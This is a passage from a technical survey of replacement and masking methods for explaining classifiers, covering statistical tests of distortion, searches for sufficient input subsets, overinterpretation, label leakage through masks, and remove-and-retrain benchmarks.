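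Far fewer draws are enough if the distance is 1 for a changed label and 0 otherwise, and no draw changes the label. If at least 5% of possible draws would change the label, the chance of seeing no change in N draws is at most 0.95ᴺ, which falls below 5% at N = 59. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses both bounds for a related test, which restores random extra components to a kept set and counts how often the label stays the same. In one photograph, the kept set was enough for the label "loggerhead sea turtle", but restoring three more features changed it to "coral reef".

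These numbers are all for one input. To estimate the average distortion over a dataset, the tester can take 738 randomly chosen inputs from it and draw noise once for each. Drawing 738 times for a single photograph gives no information about the other inputs.

### Controls

A distortion of 0.08 means little until the tester knows what other replacements would have done.

For a model that samples its answers, the most basic control is to run it again on the same input. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, collect many answers to the original prompt and many to an altered one. They compare how similar in meaning the original answers are to each other with how similar they are to the new ones. To find out how large a difference chance alone would produce, they pool the answers and repeatedly split them at random.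 When they told GPT-4 to act as a doctor before a healthcare question, the measured shift was 0.22, which could easily be mistaken for an effect without this baseline but was within the range of chance. Telling it to act as a comedian gave a shift of 0.32, which was outside that range.

Dividing D(R) by the distortion from replacing all components gives the scale an upper reference point. Zhang and Nanda similarly divide each effect on the logit difference by the gap between the clean and the fully corrupted prompt, so that 0 usually means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The ratio here can exceed 1, because effects can cancel when everything changes at once. If replacing the whole input barely changes the output, the test can't support any conclusion about the input's parts. For example, a classifier that labels nearly every scan "healthy", including pure noise, would appear to ignore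 whatever the tester replaced.

A set of components can also seem replaceable just because it is small. To check, the tester can replace, say, 99 random sets of the same size. The chosen set would have a lower distortion than all of them by luck only 1 time in 100. The random sets should also match its shape, since replacing a thousand scattered pixels damages an image differently from replacing one solid patch. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) do the same inside language models in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They compare a circuit, a small set of internal connections that supposedly performs a task, with random circuits, and they can make the comparison harder or easier by changing how they draw the random circuits.

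The remaining control is to replace something irrelevant. Shi and colleagues add a random path to a circuit, then measure the effect of removing one of the added connections. If removing an original connection has no more effect than that, the original connection is probably unnecessary. In two of the published circuits they examined, removing 20% of the connections made little difference.

A useful irrelevant part of an input is one without information, such as an empty corner of a brain scan. If noise there shifts the output, the model is responding to the noise itself. A part that cannot reach the output, such as a column that a decision tree never uses, is less useful because its distortion is zero by construction, so it can only reveal bugs in the test. A patient's name, which Rauba and colleagues use as a control that should not affect medical advice, needs more care. A model may infer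 sex or ethnicity from the name, so a change in the advice could be a finding about the model.

### Testing many components at once

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, turn replacement into a formal statistical test. Their null hypothesis is that the original output looks like a typical output after the component is replaced. They count the component as important if the original output is surprisingly extreme by comparison. They don't use the simpler null hypothesis that the output doesn't depend on the component, because a neural network's output nearly always changes slightly when any input changes, so that hypothesis would nearly always be false.

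To test this, they replace the component K times with values drawn to fit the rest of the input. Let t be a statistic of the original output, such as the score itself, and t̃ₖ the same statistic after draw k. The p-value is

p = (1 + the number of draws with t̃ₖ ≥ t) / (K + 1).

With K = 100, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

Among 1,000 components that all satisfy the null hypothesis, about 50 would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Burns and colleagues therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported components. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a target rate α. It sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most iα/N, and reports the first i components. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below α if the tests are independent or positively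 related in certain ways.

The number of draws also limits how short the list of selected components can be. With 100 components, a target of 0.2 and 100 draws, the procedure selects either no components or at least five, because the smallest possible p-value is too large for a shorter list. This may partly explain why the test found only 39% of the features that mattered on one simulated model, even though the features were independent. On that model, usually only a handful of the 100 features mattered for a given input.

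A hundred draws per component is also too slow when a large generative model has to fill each gap. Their faster version makes a single draw per component and records z = t − t̃. Under the null hypothesis, z is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of strongly negative values indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are flukes. The procedure picks a threshold z* for which

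(1 + the number with z ≤ −z*) / (the number with z ≥ z*) ≤ α.

If 30 components lie above the threshold and 5 lie below its negative, the estimate is 6/30 = 0.2. The strict guarantee requires independence, which the pixels of a photograph don't have.

In simulations with a target false discovery rate of 0.2, the actual rate exceeded the target in only one setting, where it was 0.212. The tests found over 90% of the features important to a neural network when its inputs were independent and 60% to 72% when they were correlated. For the other simulated model, correlated inputs reduced the share of important features found to almost zero.

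Burns and colleagues then applied the fast test to an image classifier, using a neural network to paint over patches of 50 photographs. The test selected 72 of the 222 patches they had marked by hand. In a photograph of two impalas, painting over the one on the left lowered the probability of "impala" only from 0.904 to 0.898, while painting over the one on the right lowered it to 0.307. The test selected the impala on the right, while LIME selected the one on the left. In 1,000 film reviews, with a target of 0.15, the test selected about 4% of 95,518 words, typically words like "terrible" and "wonderful".

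The error control accounts for chance but not for bad replacements. When the painting network unconvincingly filled a patch of empty sky in a photograph of an airship, the probability of "airship" fell from 0.970 to 0.811, and the test selected the sky. Shifting the patches by one pixel also changed the results noticeably. On average, about 75% of the patches selected in at least one of two runs were selected in both.

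*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies the same filter to features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into simpler patterns. The paper suggests reporting that at most 10% of its 129 discoveries are false. That claim is too strong, because the procedure limits the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions, and any single list may contain more than 10%.

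### Showing that a change is small

A component can have a large effect even if the test doesn't reject the null hypothesis for it. For example, if replacing a component changes a score of 0.5 to 0 or 1 with equal probability, half of the altered scores are above the original and half are below. The original therefore looks typical and the p-value is about 0.5, but the expected squared change is 0.25. A negligible change can also give the lowest possible p-value, as when a score of 0.970 becomes 0.969 on every draw.

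A test may also fail to reject because it had too few draws or because its measure misses the change. Rauba and colleagues say that a negative result from their own test means only that they detected no shift in meaning under the chosen similarity measure.

To support a claim that a part is replaceable, the tester needs an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the distortion is at least ε. The tester can declare the part replaceable only after rejecting this hypothesis, which in practice requires the upper end of a confidence interval for D(R) to lie below ε. Suppose ε is 0.05 and 738 draws give an estimate of 0.08, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.13. The tester can then conclude neither that the part is replaceable nor that it isn't, because the interval contains ε. Seeing no changed label in 59 draws passes an equivalence test with ε = 0.05, and passing with ε = 0.01 takes 299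 such draws.

The null hypothesis of Shi and colleagues' "Equivalence" test is that the circuit and the full model beat each other about equally often. A circuit passes if the data fail to reject this, which is more likely with less data, so passing does not guarantee that the two are equivalent. None of the four circuits from trained language models passed, and those failures are more informative than passes would have been.

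An equivalence test must also use new draws. Burns and colleagues warn that selecting components for their large measured effects makes those measurements too high on average. By the same logic, if a search selects a set for its low distortion, the distortion measured during the search will be too low.

### Evidence, contradiction and fragility

Two equally large changes can still mean different things. Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, separates them by following the output while an image gradually becomes visible. The method starts from two versions of an image that differ in one respect, such as the background. It blurs them into a common starting image, reveals both in matching steps, and records the difference between the two scores at each step. The difference between the fully visible images is the reference:

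- If the final difference is at least 0.02, earlier differences in the same direction count as *evidence*.
- If it is at least 0.02, earlier differences in the opposite direction count as *contradiction*.
- If it is below 0.02, all earlier differences count as *fragility*.

The three always add up to the total response. For example, differences of +0.1, −0.2 and +0.3 have an average size of 0.2, of which two thirds is evidence and one third is contradiction.

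The main trial tested 72 classifiers on ImageNet-9, a nine-class set of photographs whose backgrounds researchers have swapped. The comparison used cases from a subset of these models, matched to have almost the same total response but different behaviour, such as a label that followed the new background. In 96.4% of cases, the largest of the three components corresponded to a behaviour that was present, compared with 35.0% for total response alone.

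That gap overstates the advantage. A single number gives no reason to choose one of three categories over the others, so 35% is roughly what guessing would give. The categories also overlap with the behaviours by design, since the 0.02 threshold that defines fragility also helps define the behaviour that fragility should predict. The final difference alone was slightly better than evidence at detecting reliance on the background. It ranked a case with reliance above one without it 96% of the time, compared with 93% for evidence.

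The result on partial visibility is more useful for replacement tests. The experiment revealed the same pairs of images in two ways, by fading in the whole picture and by uncovering it patch by patch. The total response was nearly 80% higher with patches than with fading. Evidence hardly changed, while fragility more than quadrupled. The two methods ranked the models very differently by total response, with correlations of only 0.17 and 0.26 for two kinds of background swap. Rankings by evidence were much more stable, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.77. Thresholds of 0.01 and 0.05 led to the same overall conclusion.

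Much of a model's response to a partly hidden image can come from how the tester hides it. A high fragility score could result from an off-manifold input, a near-tie between two labels or poorly calibrated probabilities, and the score alone doesn't show which.

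## Searching for the parts that can be replaced

An input with 100 components has about 10³⁰ sets of components that could be replaced, so a tester can't try them all to find the largest one that leaves the output nearly unchanged. The tester has to search for promising sets instead, and a search that covers enough sets will also find some that pass the test for the wrong reasons.

### The Latent Attention Network objective

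Grimm and colleagues let gradient descent do the searching, the same method of small repeated adjustments that trains neural networks. The mask m blends the input with a draw η from the replacement distribution H:

x̃ = m · η + (1 − m) · x.

The distortion of the mask is then

D(m) = E[ L_F(F(x̃), F(x)) ],

where L_F is the chosen loss. For a classifier this is usually cross-entropy. With F(x) in place of the correct label, cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus a constant that the mask can't affect.

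Minimising D(m) alone would be pointless, because a mask of all zeros keeps the whole input and already has the lowest possible distortion. The objective therefore includes a reward for replacing things, which is a number β times the mean mask value m̄:

L(m) = D(m) − β · m̄.

There are two ways to minimise L. In the dataset version, a second network A, called the Latent Attention Network, takes the input x and returns the mask, m = A(x). Training adjusts A to make L small on average over the whole dataset, while F stays fixed. In the single-input version, gradient descent adjusts the mask values for one input directly, without a second network. Both versions need gradients backpropagated through F, but the tester doesn't have to know how F is built.

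The single-input version repeats the whole optimisation for every input (10,000 steps each in these experiments), whereas a trained network A returns a mask in one run. But A's masks are less precise. Grimm and colleagues observed that they mostly followed F's output and varied less with the details of the individual input.

### Choosing β

Suppose an input has four components, and replacing them produces distortions of 0, 0.02, 0.3 and 1.5, which add up. Fully replacing one component raises the mean mask by 1/4, which increases the reward for replacement by β/4. A component is therefore worth replacing if its distortion is less than β/4. The table adds components in order of distortion.

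| Components replaced | Distortion | L with β = 1 | L with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.02 | **−0.48** | −0.98 |
| 3 | 0.32 | −0.43 | **−1.18** |
| 4 | 1.82 | 0.82 | −0.18 |

With β = 1 the best mask replaces two components, and with β = 2 it replaces three. The last component stays until β exceeds 6.

So β sets how much extra distortion the search accepts for each additional component it replaces, but it doesn't limit the total. With β = 2, the search accepts a total distortion of 0.32, even if the tester would not. It makes sense to run the search with several values of β, measure D(R) for each result, and keep the largest replaced set that passes the decision rule. The reward per component also shrinks as the input grows. At β = 5, the reward for replacing one pixel in a 28 × 28 image is 5/784, or about 0.006.

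The table assumes that the search replaces each component fully or not at all. With squared differences and a linear model, blending a component at strength m multiplies its distortion c by m². If the distortions still add up, the best value is m = β/(8c), capped at 1. For β = 1, this gives m = 0.42 for the component with c = 0.3 and m = 0.08 for the one with c = 1.5. Rounding m at 0.5 recovers the sets in the table here, because β/(8c) is above 0.5 exactly when c is below β/4. This is not guaranteed for a trained network, so the tester has to check the rounded mask.

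### What the masks looked like

The tank pictures are the easiest case to judge because the right answer is known. With β = 1 and noise drawn from other pictures, the mask for a single picture kept the cloud and replaced the tank.

For CIFAR-10, the mask network had three hidden layers of 500 units and output one value for each of the 1,024 pixels, shared by the three colour channels. (The paper gives β as 5 in one place and 7 in another.) The masks kept tail feathers for birds, and hulls and masts for ships. Horse and deer masks were similar around the legs but differed around the head and antlers. Grimm and colleagues concluded that the classifier had learned a standard representation of each class. But the masks could also reflect the mask network, because CIFAR-10 objects are usually centred, so a network that mostly responds to the class can do fairly well with one bird-shaped template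 for all birds. The single-input masks followed the actual animals and vehicles more closely.

The mask network made a plain error on the news articles. For an article about Macintosh hardware, the 15 most important words included "controller", "memory", "boot" and "fax", none of which the article contained. Replacing a word meant setting its count to zero, so a perfect mask would have replaced every absent word without changing the input. Grimm and colleagues blame the mask network's limited capacity. Whatever the cause, the list describes the mask network and not the classifier, and running the classifier with those counts set to zero would have shown this immediately.

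The single-input masks for text used counts from other articles instead. Of the top 15 words for an article about PC hardware, 12 were in the article and three ("bike", "time" and "sale") were not. The absent words may be a real finding this time, because the dataset has topics other than computers and adding "bike" could well shift the classifier towards one of them.

*U-Noise* (2021) later applied the same idea to networks that outline objects. It learns where it can add noise to CT scans without impairing a network that marks the pancreas, and evaluates its noise masks by how well that network still performs on the noisy scans.

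### The grid behind the digits

The most elaborate experiment used handwritten digits, shrunk to 12 × 12 pixels and placed at random positions in a black 28 × 28 image. The classifier had two convolutional layers and an output layer. The mask network had one hidden layer of 100 units, with β = 5 and noise drawn from other training images. As expected, its masks kept a blob around the digit, but they also kept a regular grid of pixels across the empty background. This grid was the same for every image.

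Grimm and colleagues suggested that the classifier first uses the grid to detect that a digit is present somewhere, then attends to that place to identify the digit. If so, accuracy should fall where the grid is missing. They tested this with digits shrunk to 7 × 7, which fit more easily into the gaps. Accuracy fell towards the edges of the image, where the grid was thinnest. They then retrained both networks on images in which no digit ever appeared in the bottom right corner. The grid vanished from that corner, and accuracy there dropped.

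These experiments are well structured, since the mask led to a prediction that could have failed, but a simpler account predicts the same results. Because the noise consists of other training images, replacing the background usually pastes in part of a second digit. The output may then change because the picture contains two digits, even if the classifier doesn't use the blank background. Keeping a sparse grid of black pixels breaks up any second digit, which makes it harder to recognise and sacrifices little of the reward for replacement. The same grid works for every image because the second digit can appear anywhere.

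A 12 × 12 square can't cover every pixel equally often, however. It has 17 possible positions in each direction, and it covers a pixel in the middle of the image in about half of all draws but a corner pixel in only 1 of 289. There is little need to guard against the square at the edges, so the grid should be sparser there. In the retrained version, the empty corner is black in both the original and the noise, so replacing it changes nothing. The reward pushes the mask to 1 regardless of what the classifier does with those pixels, so the grid had to vanish.

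The drops in accuracy can also be explained without two stages. Some of the 7 × 7 digits were centred closer to the edge than any training digit, and a classifier is likely to do badly on digits in a corner where it saw none during training. The classifier's design also has no obvious place for a second stage, because its output layer adds up the results from all positions with fixed weights.

The regular spacing might come from the classifier's layout. Both convolutional layers move two pixels at a time, so an interior pixel feeds into four, six or nine positions of the second layer, in a pattern that repeats every four pixels.

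One could separate these accounts by moving small digits across the middle of the image one pixel at a time. If the classifier finds digits with the grid, accuracy should be higher when the strokes land on the grid's points than when they land between them. One could also repeat the search with noise that contains no digits. If the grid disappears, the original noise caused it.

### The smallest set within a tolerance

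Macdonald and colleagues state the search problem without β. For a tolerance ε, they ask for the size of the smallest kept set whose distortion is within it:

R(ε) = min { |K| : D(K) ≤ ε },

where D(K) is the distortion when everything outside K is random. They call this the rate-distortion function, after the theory of lossy data compression, with the kept components as the compressed version of the input and the change in the classifier's score as the error.

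Finding the exact smallest set of components that preserves the label with a given probability is infeasible for general models. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) explains why, using functions of yes-or-no inputs that small neural networks can represent. Deciding whether some set of at most k components is enough combines two hard tasks: choosing among the enormous number of sets, and checking a single set by counting how many settings of the remaining components preserve the label. This problem is among the hardest in a class called NP^PP, which researchers believe to be much harder than the class NP.

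In practice, sampling is enough to check whether a given set of components meets the threshold. It fails only when the true probability is very close to the threshold, where the result rarely matters. Finding a small set is still hard. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above zero, where d is the number of components. With d = 10,000 and α = 0.1, that factor is about 4,000, while keeping the entire input is never worse than a factor of 10,000.

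In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Gur and Eliav (2025) extended these results to networks with continuous inputs. They also showed that even approximating the smallest set remains NP-hard when the replacement is constant, although checking a set then takes only one run of the model.

These theorems concern the worst case, and the search may be much easier for an ordinary classifier. Still, a search that finds only large sufficient sets may have missed a small one, whereas a tester can confirm that a small set is sufficient by testing it. This makes it much harder to show that the model needs most of the image than to show that it can do without most of it.

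Exact search is feasible for some simpler models. *Most general explanations of tree ensembles* uses a hitting-set method for collections of decision trees. Roughly, such a method collects counterexamples, which are sets of components whose change alters the output. A sufficient set must keep at least one component from each counterexample, so the method proposes a candidate that does, checks it, and adds a new counterexample if the check fails. The paper's explanations are ranges instead of single values, for example that anyone between 1.80 and 2.50 m tall who weighs 90 to 150 kg gets the same risk rating.

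For neural networks, Macdonald and colleagues fall back on a heuristic. They give each component a score s between 0 and 1 for how far to keep it and minimise D(s) + λ · Σ sᵢ. Since s = 1 − m, this is the objective of Grimm and colleagues up to a constant, with β = λ · d. The main novelty is how they estimate D. They don't draw samples, but follow the mean and variance of the noise through the network layer by layer, treating the values at each layer as normally distributed. A linear layer is easy. A ReLU unit, which turns negative values into zero, has the mean output

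E[max(0, z)] = σ · f(μ/σ) + μ · Φ(μ/σ)

for a normal input with mean μ and standard deviation σ, where f and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. For μ = 0 and σ = 1 this is about 0.40, whereas passing only the mean through the unit would give 0. The method avoids sampling error, but it requires full access to the network and errs to the extent that the real values aren't normal.

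On a handwritten six, Macdonald and colleagues' method kept an area near the top that distinguishes a six from a zero or an eight. They compared it with other explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, by starting from pure noise and restoring each image's pixels in the order of importance each method gave. Their method reduced the distortion fastest on the digits. On STL-10, a set of colour photographs, it did best only while few pixels had been restored. The test somewhat favours their method, because the method minimises much the same quantity that the test measures.

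### Greedy removal

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, use a search that needs no gradients. It looks for a small set that keeps the model's score f above a threshold τ when the mean of the data replaces everything else:

1. Start with all components kept.
2. Try replacing each remaining component in turn, and permanently replace the one whose loss lowers the score least.
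3. Repeat until nothing is left.
4. Restore components in reverse order until the score reaches τ.

The procedure keeps replacing components after the score first falls below τ. Stopping there would be quicker but could miss a smaller set, because the score sometimes recovers as more components are replaced. After finding one set, the procedure replaces it and searches the rest of the input for another, repeating this until what remains can no longer reach τ.

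For example, suppose an input has five components, each either present or absent, and τ = 0.9. The model computes two totals and returns the higher one. The first is 0.9 if x₁ and x₂ are both present, and the second is 0.31 for each of x₃, x₄ and x₅ that is present. With everything present, the score is 0.93. Replacing x₁ or x₂ doesn't change this score, while replacing any other component lowers it to 0.9, so the search replaces one of those two first and then the other. It returns {x₃, x₄, x₅}, although {x₁, x₂} is smaller and also reaches τ. Carter and colleagues prove only that no component of the returned set is dispensable. The second round finds {x₁, x₂}.

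One pass over d components takes d(d + 1)/2 runs of the model. That is about 525,000 runs for a 32 × 32 image and 1.3 billion for a 224 × 224 image.

For 422 networks that predict where proteins bind to DNA, the method could be checked independently against known binding motifs, and the sets it found were closer to those motifs than the sets found by the methods it was compared with. In beer reviews, by contrast, the sentences that people had marked as describing the aroma were often not enough for the network to reach its own rating. A set that was enough for one network was also usually not enough for another with similar accuracy.

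### Tiny sets that look like nothing

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied greedy removal to photographs. They kept 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image, about 51 of 1,024, and set the rest to zero, which is the mean after normalisation. The results below are for a ResNet20, a small convolutional network.

| Classifier | Tested on | Accuracy |
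|---|---|---|
| Trained on whole images | whole images | 92.5% |
| Trained on whole images | selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
| Trained on whole images | random 5% of pixels | 10.0% |
| Trained on selected pixels | selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
| Trained on random pixels | random 5% of pixels | 50.3% |
| Four people | selected 5% of pixels | 19.2% |

For ImageNet, a faster version of the search used one gradient calculation to rank all the pixels and removed many at a time. On average, 9% of an image was enough for 90% confidence. The remaining pixels were often near the border. In an image of a pizza, they were on the edge of the plate and the table, and in an image of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

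Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence in pixels that mean nothing to a person. They argue that the evidence is real, not a quirk of how a network responds to strange inputs, because a new network trained only on the selected pixels classifies test images just as well. This works even when the new network has a different design from the one that selected the pixels.

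The weakness in this argument is that the first network used the whole image to select pixels that would preserve its own predicted class. The positions of the kept pixels may therefore reveal that prediction, and the new network could learn to infer it from them. Carter and colleagues deliberately used the predicted class instead of the true one, so the selection didn't depend on the true label, but it could still reveal the prediction. The new network's accuracy was 92.49%, almost exactly what it would be if it recovered the first network's predictions, which were 92.52% accurate.

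One ResNet18 trained on whole images classified its own 5% pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second, trained in the same way from a different starting point, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. Carter and colleagues infer that different networks rely on different patterns. The search could equally be finding whatever one network happens to respond to in a nearly blank image. The second network still beat the 10% expected from guessing, so the pixels carry some information. Training a network on the subsets with every kept pixel painted white would show how much of the accuracy comes from the pixels' positions.

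The original network confidently labels images that are 95% blank and that people can't recognise, and on average it is slightly more confident than on the whole images. This shows that the selected pixels are sufficient when everything else is zero, but doesn't prove that the network relies mainly on them in an ordinary photograph, which may contain many other sufficient sets. Some details also came from the search itself. One network's pixels clustered along the bottom border because of how the procedure broke ties.

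There is some evidence that the tiny sets matter in practice. They were smaller for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. Training and testing with a random 20% of pixels removed made the sets larger and raised the ResNet20's accuracy on corrupted images from 69% to 75%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images by 1.5 points.

### Masks that give away the answer

Selection can leak the label most easily when the mask network and the classifier train together. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows this with L2X, which trains one network to select components and another to predict the label from them. When L2X could select only one pixel from each handwritten digit, the predictor reached 96.0% accuracy.

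The value of a single pixel doesn't contain enough information to identify a digit. But the selecting network receives the whole image, so it can identify the digit and encode it in its choice of pixel. For example, selecting one position can stand for "3" and selecting another for "7". This code needs only ten of the image's 784 positions, one for each digit. Jethani and colleagues prove that when the label is a function of the input and there are no more classes than input components, penalizing the number of selected components makes this kind of code the best solution.

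Their remedy is to train the predictor separately, on selections made by tossing a coin for each component. Random selections carry no information about the image, so the predictor has no code to learn. A predictor trained this way, which they call EVAL-X, got 11.4% right from L2X's pixels, roughly the same as guessing. Their own selection method, REAL-X, uses such a predictor in training. It scored 93.8% by its own measure and 86.7% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked explanations of chest X-rays from four methods and put REAL-X first nearly every time.

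Joint training can also lead the selecting network to omit components that determine which others matter. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart damage, a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death, but if the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selecting network can use the troponin level to choose which image to pass on, without passing on the level itself. On simulated data with such a component, L2X and a similar method selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X selected it in all of them.

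*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a general definition of encoding. A selection encodes the label if knowing which components were selected adds information about the label beyond what their values provide. The paper's example has three fair coins, a, b and c. If c is heads, the label copies a with probability 0.9, and otherwise it copies b with probability 0.9. An explanation shows a when c is heads and b when it is tails, and never shows c. Someone who knows this rule can predict the label 90% of the time, but the value of a alone allows only 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%, so the other 20 percentage points come from the choice of coin.

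Puli and colleagues use this example to test ways of scoring explanations. Two popular scores measure how little the unselected components reveal about the label, and the leaking explanation gets the best possible result on both. EVAL-X is better, since no leaking explanation can reach its best possible score. But if an explanation may show only one coin, the leaking one still gets a higher average log-score on EVAL-X (−0.44) than one that doesn't leak and always shows a (−0.61). Their own score, STRIPE-X, adds a penalty for the leaked information. They used it on a language model that picked out words to explain the sentiment of film reviews, and found that the model's selections encoded the label even when the prompt told it to avoid this.

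*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) prevents the problem by selecting components one at a time, without access to the full input. Each choice can depend only on what earlier choices have revealed.

An important safeguard in Grimm and colleagues' setup is that F is fixed before the mask network exists, so F can't learn a code from it. The drawback is that F has to process blended images unlike those it trained on, and the search can exploit any response F already has to them. For example, if a classifier labels any ring-shaped edge "plate", a search could preserve that label by keeping a ring of arbitrary pixels on a grey background, without keeping any of the plate.

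Newer systems often omit this safeguard. For example, Formby and colleagues train the mask network and the classifier together, so their system's accuracy with half the picture covered may depend partly on the shape of the covered area.

Sufficient subset training, introduced by Bassan and colleagues in 2025, has one network produce both the prediction and the kept set. The network processes the whole input, then a copy with everything outside the kept set replaced. Training minimises the sum of three losses: one for wrong predictions, one for a changed prediction on the second run, and one for the size of the kept set. The replacement can be a constant, a random draw, or the most damaging values that an optimiser can find within a small range. In their experiments on images and text, the method produced small sufficient sets much faster than searching for them after training, with similar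 accuracy.

With a constant replacement, however, the three losses don't prevent the network from encoding information in the positions of the components it keeps and then reading it back. The method also explains a network trained for the purpose, so it can't show what an existing model relies on.

### Coarser masks and fresh tests

Giving a search fewer choices is one way to limit what it can exploit. A mask with a separate value for each pixel can form almost any shape, including fine outlines that aren't possible when the mask has to keep or replace whole patches.

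In *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) mask wavelet coefficients instead of pixels, which gives smoother results. Wavelets describe an image as a sum of small local patterns at several scales, and a few of them are enough to describe a picture made of smooth areas with sharp edges. A search that keeps few coefficients therefore returns a simplified, cartoon-like image rather than scattered dots. However, a single pixel may depend on both kept and replaced coefficients, so finding that some coefficients can be replaced doesn't mean that any pixels can be.

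Coarse masks also do little to prevent leakage. A 7 × 7 grid of patches still has 49 positions, more than enough to encode which of ten digits the image shows.

The more general remedy is to round the mask, fix it and measure its distortion again with new draws from H. This becomes more important as the search compares more sets. Suppose it compares 1,000 sets that all have a true distortion of 0.10, and estimates each with a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest estimate will be around 0.035, which is below a tolerance of 0.05. Measuring the winning set with new draws will give about 0.10.

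A mask can depend on the replacement itself, as the ring on the grey background does, and new draws from the same H won't reveal this. To detect it, the tester has to keep the same parts of the input and fill in the rest from a second distribution, such as pieces of other photographs. The plate label should then become unreliable, because the ring no longer stands out. The equivalent test for Carter and colleagues' 5% subsets is to fill the remaining 95% with something other than zeros.

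Another useful check is to apply the mask made for one image to an image of a different class. If F returns the first image's label, the mask's shape conveys that label. Guessing the class from the mask is weaker evidence, because a mask that only marks the parts F relies on to recognize a bird will often be shaped like a bird.

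## How unnatural inputs mislead, and what corrects for it

A replacement may change the output because it removes information or because it makes the input unnatural. Researchers have tried to separate these two causes by retraining the model, by correcting its outputs, and by choosing replacements that resemble ordinary data. These remedies reduce the distortion from unnatural inputs, but with some of them the result describes a different model from the original.

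### Removing and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the mean colour. A ResNet50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new networks of the same design on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 points, so most of the original drop happened because the network had not been trained on such images, rather than because the missing pixels were indispensable.

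Hooker and colleagues argue that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it as uninformative. They turned this idea into a benchmark called remove and retrain (ROAR) for methods that score pixels by importance. It replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. A good method should pick pixels whose loss the new network can't make up for. As controls, they used a random ranking and a simple edge detector, neither of which depends on the network. In total, they trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets.

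Three popular methods, including integrated gradients, did worse than the random ranking on all three image collections. They had seemed to work when the model wasn't retrained, because accuracy fell quickly no matter which pixels were removed. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps did far better than the random ranking.

Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial case with 16 variables:

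x = a · z/10 + d · η + ε/10, with y = 1 if z > 0 and y = 0 otherwise.

The number z determines the label. Only the first four entries of the vector a are nonzero, so only four variables contain z. The random number η enters all 16 variables, in proportions set by the vector d, and ε adds a little more noise. A linear model was fitted to this data, and the variables were then removed in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve that don't contain z. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, making those twelve look important. When the model was retrained, accuracy stayed level until all twelve were gone.

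They count the first result as an error, but the fitted model does use the twelve variables. The signal z/10 is small compared with the shared noise, and the variables without z help the model to estimate that noise and subtract it. A version with three variables makes this easy to check:

x₁ = z/10 + η, x₂ = z/10 + 2η, x₃ = η.

The model F = x₁ − x₃ equals z/10, so its sign always predicts y correctly. Replacing x₃ with its mean of 0 leaves z/10 + η, whose sign is right only 53% of the time, so the test without retraining correctly shows that F relies heavily on x₃, even though x₃ is useless on its own. A model trained without x₃ can use 2x₁ − x₂, which also equals z/10, so the test with retraining correctly shows that the data allow y to be predicted without x₃.

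Hooker and colleagues concede that the retrained model is not the one that produced the importance scores. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) objects to testing either with or without retraining, since retraining produces a different model and skipping it means using inputs unlike those the model meets in practice. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too, which seems reasonable. They acknowledge that stable accuracy doesn't show the removed pixels were uninformative, because redundant pixels can keep accuracy from falling.

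Retraining therefore can't show whether a claim about a particular trained model is true, but it gives a rough estimate of how much of a drop in accuracy could be due to the lost information.

### Clues that removal leaves behind

A retrained network can also learn from which parts were removed, much as a predictor can identify a digit from the position of a single selected pixel. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), work on a method called ROAD showed that the shape of the removed area leaks information about the class, and the method fills in that area instead of retraining the network.

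*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) describes another leak, which may explain why respectable methods did worse than random. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores, so it keeps pixels with strongly negative scores, which can be very informative.

Suppose that snow is more common in photographs of wolves than in photographs of huskies. Snow in a wolf picture counts towards "wolf", so it gets a positive score and is removed, but snow in a husky picture counts against "husky", so it gets a negative score and stays. In the altered dataset, snow appears only with huskies, and the retrained network can use it as a perfect sign of a husky. Cai and colleagues prove more generally that when two classes share a feature in this way, removal increases the information that the feature provides about the label.

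A negative score on part of the correct object can be accurate. A feature can raise the score of the correct class and still lower its probability, if it raises the scores of the other classes more.

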